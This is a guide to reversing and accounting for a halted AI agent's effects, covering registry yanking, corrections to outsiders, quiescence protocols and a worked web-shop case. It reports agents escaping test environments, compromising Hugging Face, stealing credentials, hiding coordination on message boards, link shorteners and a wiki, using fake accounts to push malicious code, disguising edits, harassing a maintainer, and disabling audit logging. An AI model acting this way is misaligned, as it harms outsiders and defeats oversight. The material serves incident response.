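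*PEP 592* (Stufft, 2019) sets out the principle behind yanking on PyPI. An installer should act as though a yanked version no longer exists when a person asks for it today, but should still deliver it when a computer is repeating an instruction from before the yank. PyPI's *Yanking* applies this by still allowing a request for one exact version. Cargo, Rust's installer, is stricter. According to Rust's *cargo yank*, even an exact request fails unless a lockfile already names the version, though anyone can still download the file directly.

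Go's method is the easiest to get wrong, because the installer checks for retractions only in the newest version of a library. To retract v1.0.0, the publisher usually has to release v1.0.1 with a note that retracts both. In *How to unpublish/redact/undo/retract a Go release*, Tanna (2024) describes doing this after an automated release tool published v1.0.0 of a library that should still have been at v0.x. Tanna also deleted the version labels from the repository so that the tool would not continue numbering from v1, but the proxy kept its copies. That tool followed fixed rules. It is unclear whether an AI agent has yet published a package to a public registry by mistake, but the repair would be the same.

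### Left-pad and the case against deletion

npm's rule dates from an incident in March 2016. After a dispute over a package name, the programmer Azer Koçulu removed 273 packages from npm without warning. One of them was left-pad, which many projects used without knowing it because other libraries depended on it. npm recorded hundreds of failed requests a minute. Another programmer published an identical replacement within ten minutes, but under the number 1.0.0, and some widely used tools needed exactly 0.0.3. npm had to restore the original from a backup, and the disruption lasted two and a half hours.

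Within days, npm required publishers to get help from its staff to remove versions more than 24 hours old. In January 2020, it adopted its present criteria for older packages, which let publishers remove them without staff help if the removal is unlikely to affect anyone (npm, 2020).

PyPI has kept unrestricted deletion, with similar results. In *PEP 763*, Woodruff and Challande (2024) list four disruptive cases, including the 2022 deletion of atomicwrites, which broke the testing tool pytest. They proposed allowing deletion only within 72 hours of upload but withdrew the proposal in September 2025, after discussion suggested that Python's formal proposal process wasn't the right place to set PyPI's policy. Their argument still holds, including the point that deleting a release makes it harder for outsiders to investigate what was in it. After a halt, the operator should therefore save a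 copy of the agent's release before withdrawing it.

Registries have no good measure of how much harm a deletion would do. OpenSSF's *package deletion policies*, guidance from an open-source security group, notes that anyone can inflate download counts. Whether other packages depend on a package is better evidence, but a rule that blocks deletion on that basis can backfire. Somebody once published an npm package called "everything" that depended on every public package, which prevented owners from deleting their packages. PyPI couldn't apply such a rule because it doesn't know which packages depend on which.

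Every registry makes an exception for malware, which staff can remove whatever its age, but usually somebody has to report it first. Bieniek (2025) announced in *crates.io* a button for reporting suspicious packages, because the registry's small, mostly volunteer team can't check every release. PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and closed 66% of them within four hours of the report, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. That figure doesn't include the time before anyone noticed the malware.

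Leaked secrets also justify removing a package, but removal doesn't make them secret again. npm's *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!* explains that several thousand mirrors copy each public package within two or three seconds. npm notifies the mirrors when it deletes something but can't make them delete their copies. The publisher has to treat the secret as stolen from the moment it was published and replace it.

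### What to do after a bad release

If a release contains harmful code, the operator should withdraw it at once and accept that some builds will fail. If it is only faulty, the operator should publish a fixed version before withdrawing the old one. Rust's documentation gives the example of a library whose version 1.5.0 is the only one that works with another package. If the publisher yanks 1.5.0 before releasing 1.5.1, new projects can't use that other package.

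| Step | What it achieves | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke any secret in the package | Makes every copy of the secret useless | Anything somebody did with it beforehand |
| Publish a fixed version with a higher number | Reaches projects that accept newer versions, at their next update | Projects that ask for the bad version exactly or have locked it |
| Yank, deprecate or retract the bad version | Steers new projects away from it or warns them | Existing lockfiles, caches, mirrors and container images |
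| Issue a security advisory | Alerts teams that check their libraries against advisories | Teams that don't check |
| Notify known dependents | Lets their owners update, rebuild and redeploy | Private projects, and people further down the chain |

A project that accepts any 1.x version will pick up a fix numbered 1.5.2 but not one numbered 2.0.0, so if an agent or a person numbers the fix 2.0.0, it won't reach most of the projects that need it.

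The explanation attached to a withdrawal matters too, because it may be the only information about it that a stranger sees. *An Empirical Study of Yanked Releases in the Rust Package Registry* (Li, Cogo and Bezemer, 2022) found that only 5.3% of packages with yanked releases included a reason. Users can also miss a warning. When Codecov deleted its Python package in 2023 after a long deprecation period, many users were surprised because the warnings had appeared only in the logs of automated builds.

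The operator can start by notifying the dependents listed in the registry. That list covers only public packages, so it won't include a company that uses the library in a private program. The operator can reach such users only through the advisory, the package's page and any mailing list.

The operator should also check for releases missing from the agent's log. crates.io can email a package's owners whenever somebody publishes a new version. On PyPI, an agent with a publishing token could once add files to a widely trusted release that was years old. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) describes the change that ended this in July 2026. The operator can now limit the search for added files to releases that were less than 14 days old during the run.

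### How long withdrawn versions last

Li and colleagues studied all 48,823 packages on crates.io in October 2020 and found that 46% had directly adopted at least one release that its owner yanked. Owners also yank releases for harmless reasons, such as a wrong version number, so the 46% does not measure danger. Yanking itself left 4,158 releases (1.4%) without a usable version of a package they needed.

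A package removed from one place often remains available in another. In *Beyond Takedown*, Bae and Yagemann (2026) traced an attack in which somebody republished legitimate Go libraries with malware added. They scanned what had passed through Google's proxy and found 2,289 malicious versions. The attackers hosted the code on GitHub, and at least 99.4% of the versions that had since disappeared from there were still available from the proxy. Deleting a repository doesn't remove the proxy's copies, but Google can act on them. Its Go team dealt with 1,377 versions after Bae and Yagemann reported them.

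Removed packages can also remain available on mirrors that lag behind the main registries. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) found packages that had persisted this way.

These studies measure adoption and availability, not how long a withdrawn version keeps running on servers. The case of atomicwrites suggests that it can be years. Its maintainer has archived the project, yet the package still had about 4.5 million downloads a month in October 2024.

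For half of the npm vulnerabilities in *Original Sin of npm* (2026), at least five years and 11 months passed between the first vulnerable release and a public advisory. An operator who already knows that an agent's release is bad can issue an advisory the same day.

### Shai-Hulud 2.0

In November 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud 2.0 spread through npm. It stole credentials from the machines it infected, posted them in public GitHub repositories and used its access to infect more packages. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites figures from the security company Datadog, which counted 796 infected packages with more than 20 million combined weekly downloads. The download figure measures how popular the packages normally were, not how many machines the worm reached.

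The worm was ordinary malware and involved no AI agent. A faulty release from an agent wouldn't copy itself as the worm did, but it would reach its first victims the same way, through routine installations.

Removing the infected versions from npm could stop new infections but could not repair a machine that was already infected. Its owner also had to replace every credential the worm could have read, remove the stolen data from GitHub and check for packages published under the owner's name. If the worm could neither spread nor send out stolen data, it destroyed the files in the user's home directory. Disconnecting the machine from the network, normally a sensible first step, might therefore have triggered the damage, so it would have been safer to freeze the process first.

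A short delay before updating would protect many projects from a release like this. In July 2026, GitHub made a three-day wait the default in Dependabot, its tool for updating libraries, according to Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security*. GitHub chose three days because most such attacks are over by then.

### The web shop's library

Suppose the shop's library is on npm, where it has 70,000 downloads a week. The agent published the faulty version at 13:15, and the operator withdraws it at 16:15, after finishing with the database. At an even rate, the number of downloads in those three hours is:

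70,000 ÷ 7 ÷ 24 × 3 = 1,250

Withdrawing it at 14:15 would have cut this to about 417. The operator or a colleague should have done so then, since it takes only a command or two.

The even rate is an assumption. Downloads probably peak during working hours, and some of the 70,000 downloads are of older versions. Mirrors also copy each new version in a burst during its first minutes.

Even an exact count of downloads can overstate or understate the number of installations. npm's *numeric precision matters* explains that npm counts every package file it delivers, including those sent to build servers, mirrors and robots that analyze packages. One developer used automated downloads to give a package with no users almost a million downloads a week. But npm would count only one download if a company's mirror fetched a package once and passed it to 200 programmers, even if one of them built it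 into a container image that runs on 50 servers.

Download counts also miss installations from a local cache. In 2016 npm estimated that about 66% of installations needed no download because the files were already on the machine. The share would be lower for a version three hours old, because each machine has to download a new version at least once before reusing it. For such a version, 1,250 downloads would mean fewer than the roughly 3,700 installations that the 66% rate implies.

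The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* shows how a publisher on PyPI can search public download records by version, time and installer. In its example, pip, the standard Python installer, accounted for 93% of one package's downloads over 30 days. Counting only pip downloads excludes many mirrors and robots, but the publisher still can't see what a company's own mirror passed on.

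The shop's operator probably can't delete the version. It is only three hours old, but npm's 72-hour rule is meant for new packages without dependents, and a library this popular almost certainly has some. The operator publishes a fixed version, deprecates the faulty one with a message that names the fix, issues an advisory if the fault affects security, and writes to the owners of public packages that depend on the library. In the effect inventory, the operator records the release time, the withdrawal time and the estimate of 1,250 downloads, and lists the number of copies still in use as unknown.

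## Correcting effects on other organisations and people

A publisher can withdraw a release from a package registry with a command, but most of an agent's effects on outsiders have no equivalent, so the operator depends on other people's cooperation. Even with cooperation, people can't unlearn what they have read. The operator also can't see all of these effects, since a customer may forward an email or a supplier may act on an order without telling the operator. And the operator has no right to change another company's records, even if the agent left behind a password that would allow it.

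### What an agent can leave with outsiders

| Effect | What the operator can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Send a correction, and change any page the email links to | The original, forwarded copies and whatever the reader has done |
| Public post | Delete it, or ask the site's owner to | Notification emails, archives and copies on other sites |
| Support ticket | Close it with an explanation, and ask what staff did about it | Changes the staff made and the time they spent |
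| Order or contract | Ask to cancel it | A bill, if the other side refuses or has already spent money |
| Call to another firm's system | Use that system's own cancellation, then ask a person to confirm it | Steps the system has already started at other firms |
| Account at another service | Save a copy, remove the contents, then close it | Posts that stay up after the account closes |

Suppose one of the four queued messages that the web shop's workers processed before 14:01 was an order for packaging, and the supplier's system automatically accepted it and booked a courier from a third company. Deleting the order's record from the shop's database would cancel neither the order nor the courier, and could destroy the reference number the supplier needs to find the order. Cancelling through the supplier's website might not stop the courier, so the operator should also phone the supplier and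 ask what else the order set off.

Whether the shop has to pay depends on the contract and the country, but blaming the software is a weak defence. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer who had relied on wrong information from the airline's chatbot.

If an agent has published an accusation against a named person, the operator should ask that person whether they prefer deletion or a public correction. Deleting the post doesn't reach people who have already read it, but a correction repeats the accusation to people who missed it. In a February 2026 case recorded by the AI Incident Database, the maintainers of Matplotlib, a Python charting library, turned down a coding agent's code. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, reported that the agent had researched him and published a blog post accusing him of bias.

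### What recall and deletion achieve

"Recalling" an email usually means either cancelling it before it is sent or removing it after delivery. Gmail holds each message for up to 30 seconds before sending it, so its undo button cancels the message before the commit point. Outlook's recall can remove a delivered message, but only from mailboxes in the sender's organisation, so it may help with an agent's emails to colleagues but not with those to the shop's customers.

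Deleting a chat message or public comment is worthwhile because it hides the text from later readers and keeps other software agents from acting on it. But it doesn't remove the notification on someone's phone, and GitHub emails new comments to everyone following the discussion, so a deleted comment stays in their inboxes.

If a sent email links to the operator's own website, the operator can still put a correction on the linked page and disable or limit any discount code in the email, although the email's wording is fixed.

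Psychologists have found that people often go on relying on a false claim after reading a retraction, even one they remember and accept. A retraction works better if it replaces the false claim with the true explanation. A message that says only "Please ignore our last email" is therefore a poor correction. It should also state what the email got wrong and give the right information.

### The AI Security Institute's test

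The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, an agent in one of its security tests submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The agent ran on Anthropic's model Mythos 5. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), a security alert came on the morning of 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour.

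By then the agent's work was spread across several services. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the maintainer closed the code change for security reasons. GitHub, which hosts the project, told Reuters (2026) that it had suspended the fake accounts. AISI worked with GitHub to remove other material the agent had left there.

GitHub had no control over the agent's other side effects. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that lists emails to two maintainers, five file transfers, and the agent's brief access to the isolated environment in which a suspicious outsider tested the code. AISI could warn these people, but only they could delete the emails or wipe the test environment.

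AISI notified GitHub before publishing its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery, and worked with GitHub to notify the users the agent had dealt with. According to SC Media, those AISI contacted included Anthropic, OpenAI, the maintainer and Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student.

Demir publicly warned the maintainer about the code, and two accounts then argued that he was wrong. He told Reuters that their arguments "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He believed he was dealing with a human hacker until AISI contacted him. Only AISI could tell him that a single agent was behind both accounts. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though that evidently excludes the time Demir and the maintainer spent dealing with the attack.

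The case also shows why a correction should start from the agent's log rather than from what is now online. When Demir challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so someone who opened the page afterwards would have seen something different from what he saw. The agent had also left public messages with instructions for other agents on reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Closing the accounts and deleting the messages would have stopped that, but a correction addressed to people might not have.

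### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal security tests left their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, except the last, which comes from outside investigators.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5–6 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal package service offline, revokes the agents' credentials and rebuilds the service |
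| 7 July | The security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents have a message board and internet access again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | Agents in a separate test reuse key material left by earlier agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |
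| 21–24 September | Outside investigators tell Hugging Face, then OpenAI, about data that is still public |

The first cleanup removed the unauthorised access that staff knew about, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or how much it mattered. Some of the agents that built the second board also ran on a model that had been in training while the first board existed. Rebuilding a service can't remove anything a model may have learned from using it. OpenAI restarted the tests before it had dealt with either problem, and Hugging Face was harmed as a result.

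In the second, much broader cleanup, on 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down by 23 July, but it found and shut down another version on 29 July.

The agents had also left material on services that belonged to neither company. From 9 to 13 July they stored stolen credentials and other files in a stranger's account on a storage service, using login details that were already public. OpenAI saved copies of the public files as evidence and arranged for their removal. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reports that, beyond Hugging Face, the agents compromised four accounts on four services and had read-only access to two of those accounts. OpenAI found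 no evidence of a wider effect on those services.

On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the stored files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. It then revoked all the exposed access keys that month, according to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*.

That investigation, published on 25 September, found that much of what the agents had left online was still there after more than two months. Agents had used a public link-shortening service to create almost a million links, which held fragments of code and data. The investigators reassembled these fragments into more than 80,000 items, some containing Hugging Face keys. Hugging Face recognised the contents and knew that the agents had used link shorteners, but it hadn't known about these links.

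The stolen keys, the most dangerous part of the material, no longer worked. Revoking keys doesn't protect other stolen information, though. Hugging Face asked the investigators to remove usernames and details of its internal systems before publishing, and they also withheld the names of the link services. An operator who publishes a list of what an agent left behind should withhold similar details, or strangers will be able to use the list to find it.

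### How to make a correction

The procedure has five steps:

1. Identify everyone the agent reached, using its log, the mail server's history and the records of any account it used.
2. Tell them which messages or actions were automated, what was false, what is true and what they need to do.
3. Ask them to delete anything private or harmful.
4. Offer redress, such as a refund, payment for their time or the cost of cancelling an order.
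5. Give them a named person to contact, and keep that contact open.

The first step is hardest when the agent has posted on sites that its operator doesn't know about. In a separate case, ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that researchers documented about 18,000 agent posts on a German wiki that had seen only about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers attributed the posts to OpenAI's agents, partly because nearly all the edits came from a cloud service that OpenAI often uses. In Willison's timeline, activity stopped on 22 June apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July. The public didn't learn of the posts until September.

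Outsiders then found more sites within hours. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the published data to an AI agent and had it search the web for the odd names and repeated phrases in the posts. The group he belongs to says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Fortune's *OpenAI rogue AI agents reached 12 more websites* (2026) also describes messages and shared data on newly identified sites. An operator with the original logs can run the same search with far less guesswork, and should do so before outsiders have to.

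An operator who asks a recipient to delete a message should leave the choice to them, because they may need it as evidence for a complaint or a claim. The operator should explain what is sensitive in the message and ask for a reply, but can't verify that the recipient has deleted it.

The contact needs to stay open for months. The links to Hugging Face's data came to light more than two months after the intrusion, long after a contact set up for the first fortnight would have closed.

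### Prompt notice or complete notice

An early notice will contain gaps and perhaps mistakes, but waiting for complete information may make it too late to help. Hugging Face chose to publish early. In its first notice, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported access to some internal datasets and credentials and said it was still checking whether customer data was affected.

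According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face then revised its account several times. On 27 July it added a detailed timeline and its findings on customer content, and it later corrected how long the intrusion had lasted. On 30 July it corrected which outside parties were involved, clarifying that the maintainers of ExploitGym, the security test the agents were taking, had played no part in the deployment.

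Publishing early was still right. Waiting until 30 July would have given customers two weeks less to check their own accounts. Four days later, the notice probably also helped OpenAI connect its agents to the intrusion. The mistake about outsiders was avoidable, because customers could protect themselves without knowing whose software the attacker had used.

An operator can send two notices. The first should go out within hours to anyone who needs to act urgently, such as by replacing a key, ignoring an invoice or leaving a file unopened. It should give only confirmed facts, state what is still unknown and blame nobody outside the operator's organisation. The second, a full explanation, can wait until somebody has checked it. If the recipient has nothing urgent to do, one complete message is better than two. A legal deadline for notification overrides this choice.

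Notices also take up other people's time, which matters most when those people are volunteers. At ten seconds per post, the wiki's volunteers would need 50 hours to remove all 18,000 posts. The operator should offer to do that work or pay for it, and supply an exact list of the posts so the site's owner can delete them in bulk. One message from a person who can answer questions is enough. Having a second agent open a support ticket for every affected page would add to the damage.

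### The web shop's 300 emails

While the operator repairs the database, a colleague takes over the emails. The mail server's history shows that the agent sent all 300 at 13:45. Each promised next-day delivery, which the shop doesn't offer, and contained an unapproved code for 20% off. Six also included another customer's name and address.

| Time | What the colleague does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
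| 14:20 | Stops all automatic mailings and saves copies of the emails | Nothing else goes out, and the evidence is safe |
| 14:30 | Puts a correction on the page that the emails link to | Customers who open the email late see the right delivery time |
| 14:35 | Limits the code to one use by each of the 300 customers | Someone may have posted it on a coupon site |
| 14:40 | Phones or writes to the six people whose addresses leaked, and to the six who received them | These customers may have something to do at once |
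| 15:00 | Sends the general correction to all 300 | They learn what was wrong before most of them order |

The colleague decides to honour the discount. If the average order is $60, each use costs the shop $12, so the shop would lose at most $3,600 if all 300 customers used the code, and $360 if one in ten did. Withdrawing the offer would save less than the shop might spend on complaints.

The delivery promise is different because the shop can't keep it for everyone. By 15:00, 18 customers have ordered with the code. The colleague offers each of them a free cancellation or delivery by express courier, which costs the shop $15 per order and at most $270 in total.

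The correction goes to all 300 addresses, including those where the first email appears unopened, because many mail programs make records of opening unreliable. It reads: "At 13:45 today, an automated system sent you an email that nobody here had checked. It promised next-day delivery, but our normal delivery time is three working days. You can still use the 20% discount once. If you ordered because of the delivery promise, reply to this email and we will put it right." It asks for no password or payment details, since a fraudster could send a similar email. The shop also posts the same text on its home page.

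Some of these customers may also be among the 45 whose orders are missing delivery instructions. The colleague compares the two lists before sending anything. For customers on both lists, the colleague adds the question about instructions to the correction, so that nobody receives two apologies.

The leak of the six addresses still can't be undone. The colleague asks the recipients to delete the emails, and five reply that they have. The sixth doesn't answer, so the colleague tells the customer whose address was in that email that a stranger may still have it.

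## Checking that the cleanup is complete

By 16:15 the web shop's operator has dealt with every known effect of the halted agent, but has not yet shown quiescence, which means that nothing the agent authorised can still cause a new effect. An afternoon without new effects is weak evidence of quiescence, because there would have been none even if the 02:00 job were still waiting to run.

Meeting the rules for ordinary retirement doesn't show that the cleanup is complete either. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a system that retires an agent once a grace period has expired, its users have moved elsewhere and it has no active traffic. An agent whose only remaining job is scheduled for 02:00 has no traffic at 20:00, so it could meet all three conditions with the job still pending.

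### The quiescence protocol

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that ends in a signed certificate of quiescence. The certificate covers one grant of authority, such as the permission the shop's operator gave the agent at 13:10. The protocol has six steps:

1. **Record a cut-off.** A central ledger retires the grant, so nobody can issue or pass on authority under it. The same entry fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already sent between them under the grant.
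2. **Find the work that depends on the grant.** Work with another valid source of authority may continue, but only after a new authorisation under that source.
3. **Install a fence at each place where effects occur.** From then on, the service there refuses work under the retired grant. It issues a receipt for each such effect that it accepted before the fence and that was still open at the cut-off or arrived after it.
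4. **Account for every message in transit.** Each message has its own identifier and must end in one of three ways: a listed service accepts it, a fence refuses it, or it expires under an enforced deadline.
5. **Collect a signed statement from each service.** It covers the fence, any remaining work, and the messages sent and received.
6. **Compare the statements and give a verdict.**

The services can't all install their fences at the moment of the cut-off. Suppose the ledger retires the grant at 14:00:00 and the mail service installs its fence at 14:00:20. An email that the service accepted at 14:00:10 needs a receipt but doesn't break the protocol. Each service only has to determine whether it accepted an effect before or after its own fence, so the services' clocks don't have to agree.

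The verdict is "not quiescent" if the evidence shows that anything is still live, such as a running sub-agent, even if other evidence is missing. It is "indeterminate" if nothing is known to be live but some evidence is missing or contradictory. It is "quiescent" only if the statements are complete and consistent. A timeout never changes another verdict to "quiescent". An operator has something to stop when the verdict is "not quiescent", but needs to find out more when it is "indeterminate".

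### Why two empty queues prove nothing

Two services can each correctly report an empty queue while a message is travelling between them. Suppose service P sends a message to service Q at 14:00:00. P reports an empty queue at 14:00:01 and Q does the same at 14:00:02, but the message reaches Q at 14:00:03, and Q can then act on it. Checking both queues again may not help, because Q could have sent the message back to P in the meantime.

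The protocol catches the message by comparing identifiers. P's statement lists the message as sent, but no statement records its outcome, so the verdict is "not quiescent". Comparing totals would be less reliable. If one message went missing and another arrived twice, the services would still count two sent and two received.

Zhu and Wang adapt this method from 1980s research on detecting when a computation spread over many machines has finished. They extend it to objects such as timers and access keys, which can lead to an effect even when every program is idle.

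### What the tests show

Zhu and Wang ran 17 test cases, including seven in which only a fence stopped the late effect, and all ended as they had specified in advance. Of the 11 cases that produced a verdict, the verdict was quiescent in six, not quiescent in three and indeterminate in two. A separately written checking program agreed with all 17 results and rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered to hide an error.

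The tests involved no real provider. The effects were entries in a local file, and the "services" were labels within the test program. The tests show that the rules work as designed, but not that a real mail or cloud provider could supply the statements those rules require. Many probably couldn't today, since common agent protocols guarantee only an attempt to cancel. For now, an operator can use the tested protocol as a checklist of the evidence to ask for.

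Liu and colleagues compared their own standard for a completed revocation with looser ones. In an audit of eight cases derived from their fault tests, accepting a stored revocation notice as completion gave seven false positives. Waiting until the gateways had confirmed enforcement still gave five, while also checking for effects gave none. The cases were chosen to include faults, so these aren't everyday error rates. The results support checking for the effects themselves as well as collecting confirmations.

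### Services that no outsider can certify

Some services offer neither an inventory of their pending work nor a fence against it. Zhu and Wang argue that no outside observer can reliably certify such a service as quiescent. Their proof compares two situations. In one, the service has finished all of the agent's work. In the other, a delayed task can still cause an effect. If both look identical from outside, any test based on outside observations must produce the same result in both, or the same odds of each result if the test involves chance. A test that returns "quiescent" is wrong in the second situation, and one that never returns it fails to recognise the first, so the only safe verdict is "indeterminate".

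The argument holds only if the two situations are indistinguishable, and they may not be, even without an inventory or a fence. Pending work might show up elsewhere, for example as an amount reserved on a card. A service might also delete every unfinished request after 24 hours, so an operator who can trust that limit can rule out the delayed task a day later. In their discussion of threats, Zhu and Wang define an opaque service more narrowly, as one that also lacks an enforced expiry and any effect that others can observe independently.

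If the service can act only by calling the shop's own systems, the shop can block it by refusing those calls. This wouldn't stop a service that emails customers directly. The provider's staff can also inspect the service from the inside, though their written answer is only as reliable as their search.

The proof rules out certainty, but an operator can still make a reasonable estimate. Suppose that 5% of requests that seem to have failed are in fact pending, and that 99% of those take effect within a day, where the operator would notice. After a day without any sign of the effect, the chance that the request is still pending is:

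(0.05 × 0.01) ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0005, or about one in 1,900

That may be good enough for a $20 order. It would be far too optimistic if the agent had deliberately chosen a long delay.

### Quiet, accounted for and repaired

An operator can know that a halted agent will cause no further effects without knowing which effects have already occurred. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel business whose agent requests a $200 hotel payment. No reply arrives, so the business pauses the agent. If the payment then goes through but the reply is lost, no further payment can occur, but the business doesn't know that it has paid.

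Their solution tracks three sets: J, the requests the payment service has recorded; R, those that can still lead to a payment; and E, those that already have. The service records each request before authorising it, so every request in R or E is also in J. A fence then stops J from growing, but requests the service authorised earlier can still lead to payments until R is empty. After that, E can no longer change, and a truthful answer about each request in J gives the exact list of payments.

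Nandi and colleagues proved this with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and tested it with a simulated payment provider. The result depends on every payment going through the service. If somebody pays with a second credential, the service's records contain no sign of that payment. An operator has to find any ways to pay outside the service before relying on the list.

Although the web shop's audit log is missing, the operator can find out what can still happen by listing the jobs, messages and keys that exist now. But the records needed to find out what happened between 13:35 and 14:16 may not exist.

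A quiescent system can still be damaged. If the shop's operator had only stopped all pending work and revoked every credential, the database column would still be missing and 300 customers would still expect next-day delivery. Zhu and Wang's certificate explicitly excludes undoing earlier effects. The shop can also be quiescent while strangers keep installing the agent's library, which passed its commit point at 13:15. *AI Debris* (2026) makes the similar point that biased decisions and dependent work routines can outlast the withdrawal of a whole AI system.

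An operator may also restore every setting while a waiting job is still due to change one back, so neither check can replace the other.

An operator doesn't always need full quiescence. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes it from effect closure, which allows earlier work to finish if it can cause only acceptable effects. For example, a merge can safely continue if GitHub will carry it out only on the approved version of the code. Blocking new uses of a permission achieves neither quiescence nor effect closure, as the delayed Kafka write showed.

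### Evidence that an agent's work is closed

Moon Lee's *From Revocation to Closure* (2026), a technical note on decommissioning AI agents, describes the evidence needed to call an agent's work closed. According to Zhu and Wang, Lee's framework groups the evidence under authority, execution, commitment and operational state, and a verifier checks it against a declared specification. In the web shop, that evidence might include a refused request made with the old key, a process list without the sub-agent, the supplier's confirmation that an order was cancelled, and a schedule without the 02:00 job.

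Lee's verifier checks evidence but can't stop anything. It could be used with Zhu and Wang's protocol, which stops the work and collects the evidence. Whether used together or separately, they cover only what is on the list of things to check. If the shop's specification left out the supplier, the cleanup would still pass as long as the evidence about everything else was perfect.

Operators can't count on an agent's documentation to provide such a list. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed 63 public papers and other materials about agents and found recovery or rollback clearly present in two and partly present in 38. The systems may have controls that these materials don't mention, so an operator should ask the supplier about them before the run.

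### A closing procedure

The operator should first write down what the check has to show. Zhao requires a claim to specify, before anyone reads the records, the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "The agent has been cleaned up" is too vague. A better claim for the shop is "No process, job, message or credential from the run that began at 13:10 can still change anything in the shop's accounts." The evidence would be each service's own lists of these items, and one live item from the run would disprove the claim.

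Next, somebody should repeat the inventory, preferably a second person who hasn't seen the first list. The overlap between the two lists helps show how many effects both may have missed. If the first search found ten effects, the second found nine, and eight were on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 10 × 9 ÷ 8, or about 11. The two searches together also found 11, which is reassuring. But the estimate assumes that the searches were independent, and two people who rely on the same incomplete log will miss the same effects.

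The second search should include work that begins because the agent has stopped. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Ideally, the operator disables that task before the halt. After an emergency halt, the task may already have run.

After restoring settings, the operator should test what should still work as well as what should fail. After closing the firewall rule, for example, the operator should also check that customers can still open the shop. Sending a harmless request with the disabled key tests two repairs at once, because the provider should refuse the request and the audit log should record it.

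The operator should store copies of evidence in an account that no agent can use, and check that each copy opens before deleting the original. The copies may contain customers' data, so they need restricted access and their own deletion date.

The operator should then watch for recurrence until after the latest of these dates:

- the next run of the least frequent schedule the agent could have changed
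- the expiry of the longest-lived credential it held or created
- the end of the longest retry period at any service it used

Watching can't replace a search, since an undiscovered job might be scheduled for next year. It also reveals little about what will happen when agents return to work. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that one successful path is enough to prove an attack, while proving recovery requires checking every place where the attack's influence could reappear. They found little research that tests repairs after an agent resumes learning. New agents at OpenAI rebuilt a message board after a cleanup, so an operator should check saved memories and instructions, then give the next agent limited permissions and watch it closely.

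Finally, the operator should record what is still unknown. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the authorisation for a timed-out request on file too, until the service confirms what happened. The closing record should also list the conclusions that its evidence doesn't support, as *Record Sufficiency* (2026) recommends. For example, someone summarising the record six months later should not turn "We found no record of a stranger reading customer files" into "No stranger read customer files".

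### The web shop's final account

The morning after the halt, a colleague repeats the inventory and finds two disks that remained after the operator deleted the 12 servers. The colleague copies the disks, then deletes them. The agent's access key was valid for 90 days, so the operator watches for attempts to use it and closes the case on day 91.

| No. | Effect | Final status | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
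| 1 | Deployed code change | Compensated | The operator reverted it; staff contacted the 45 customers whose orders lacked delivery instructions, and two parcels shipped without them |
| 2 | Dropped database column | Restored | The column is back, with every instruction entered before 13:20 |
| 3 | Job set for 02:00 | Restored | The operator deleted it before it ran |
| 4 | 40 queued messages | Compensated | The operator deleted 36; of the four that took effect, three were stock updates that the operator reversed, and one was a packaging order that the supplier cancelled for a $25 courier fee |
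| 5 | Sub-agent | Unknown | It stopped at 14:04, but no record shows which customer files it read |
| 6 | 12 rented servers | Compensated | The operator deleted them after an hour, at a cost of $36 |
| 7 | Access key | Unknown | It stopped working, but no record shows whether anyone had used it to read files |
| 8 | Open firewall rule | Unknown | The operator closed it and rebuilt the exposed servers, but login records are incomplete |
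| 9 | Audit logging switched off | Permanent | Logging is back on, but 41 minutes of records are missing |
| 10 | Published library version | Permanent | A fixed version is available, but copies of the faulty one remain in use |
| 11 | 300 emails | Compensated for 294, permanent for six | All 300 customers received a correction, but six emails had disclosed another customer's address |

Thirty customers used the discount, which cost the shop $360, and 12 chose express delivery, which cost $180. With the servers and the courier fee, the total is $601, not counting staff time.

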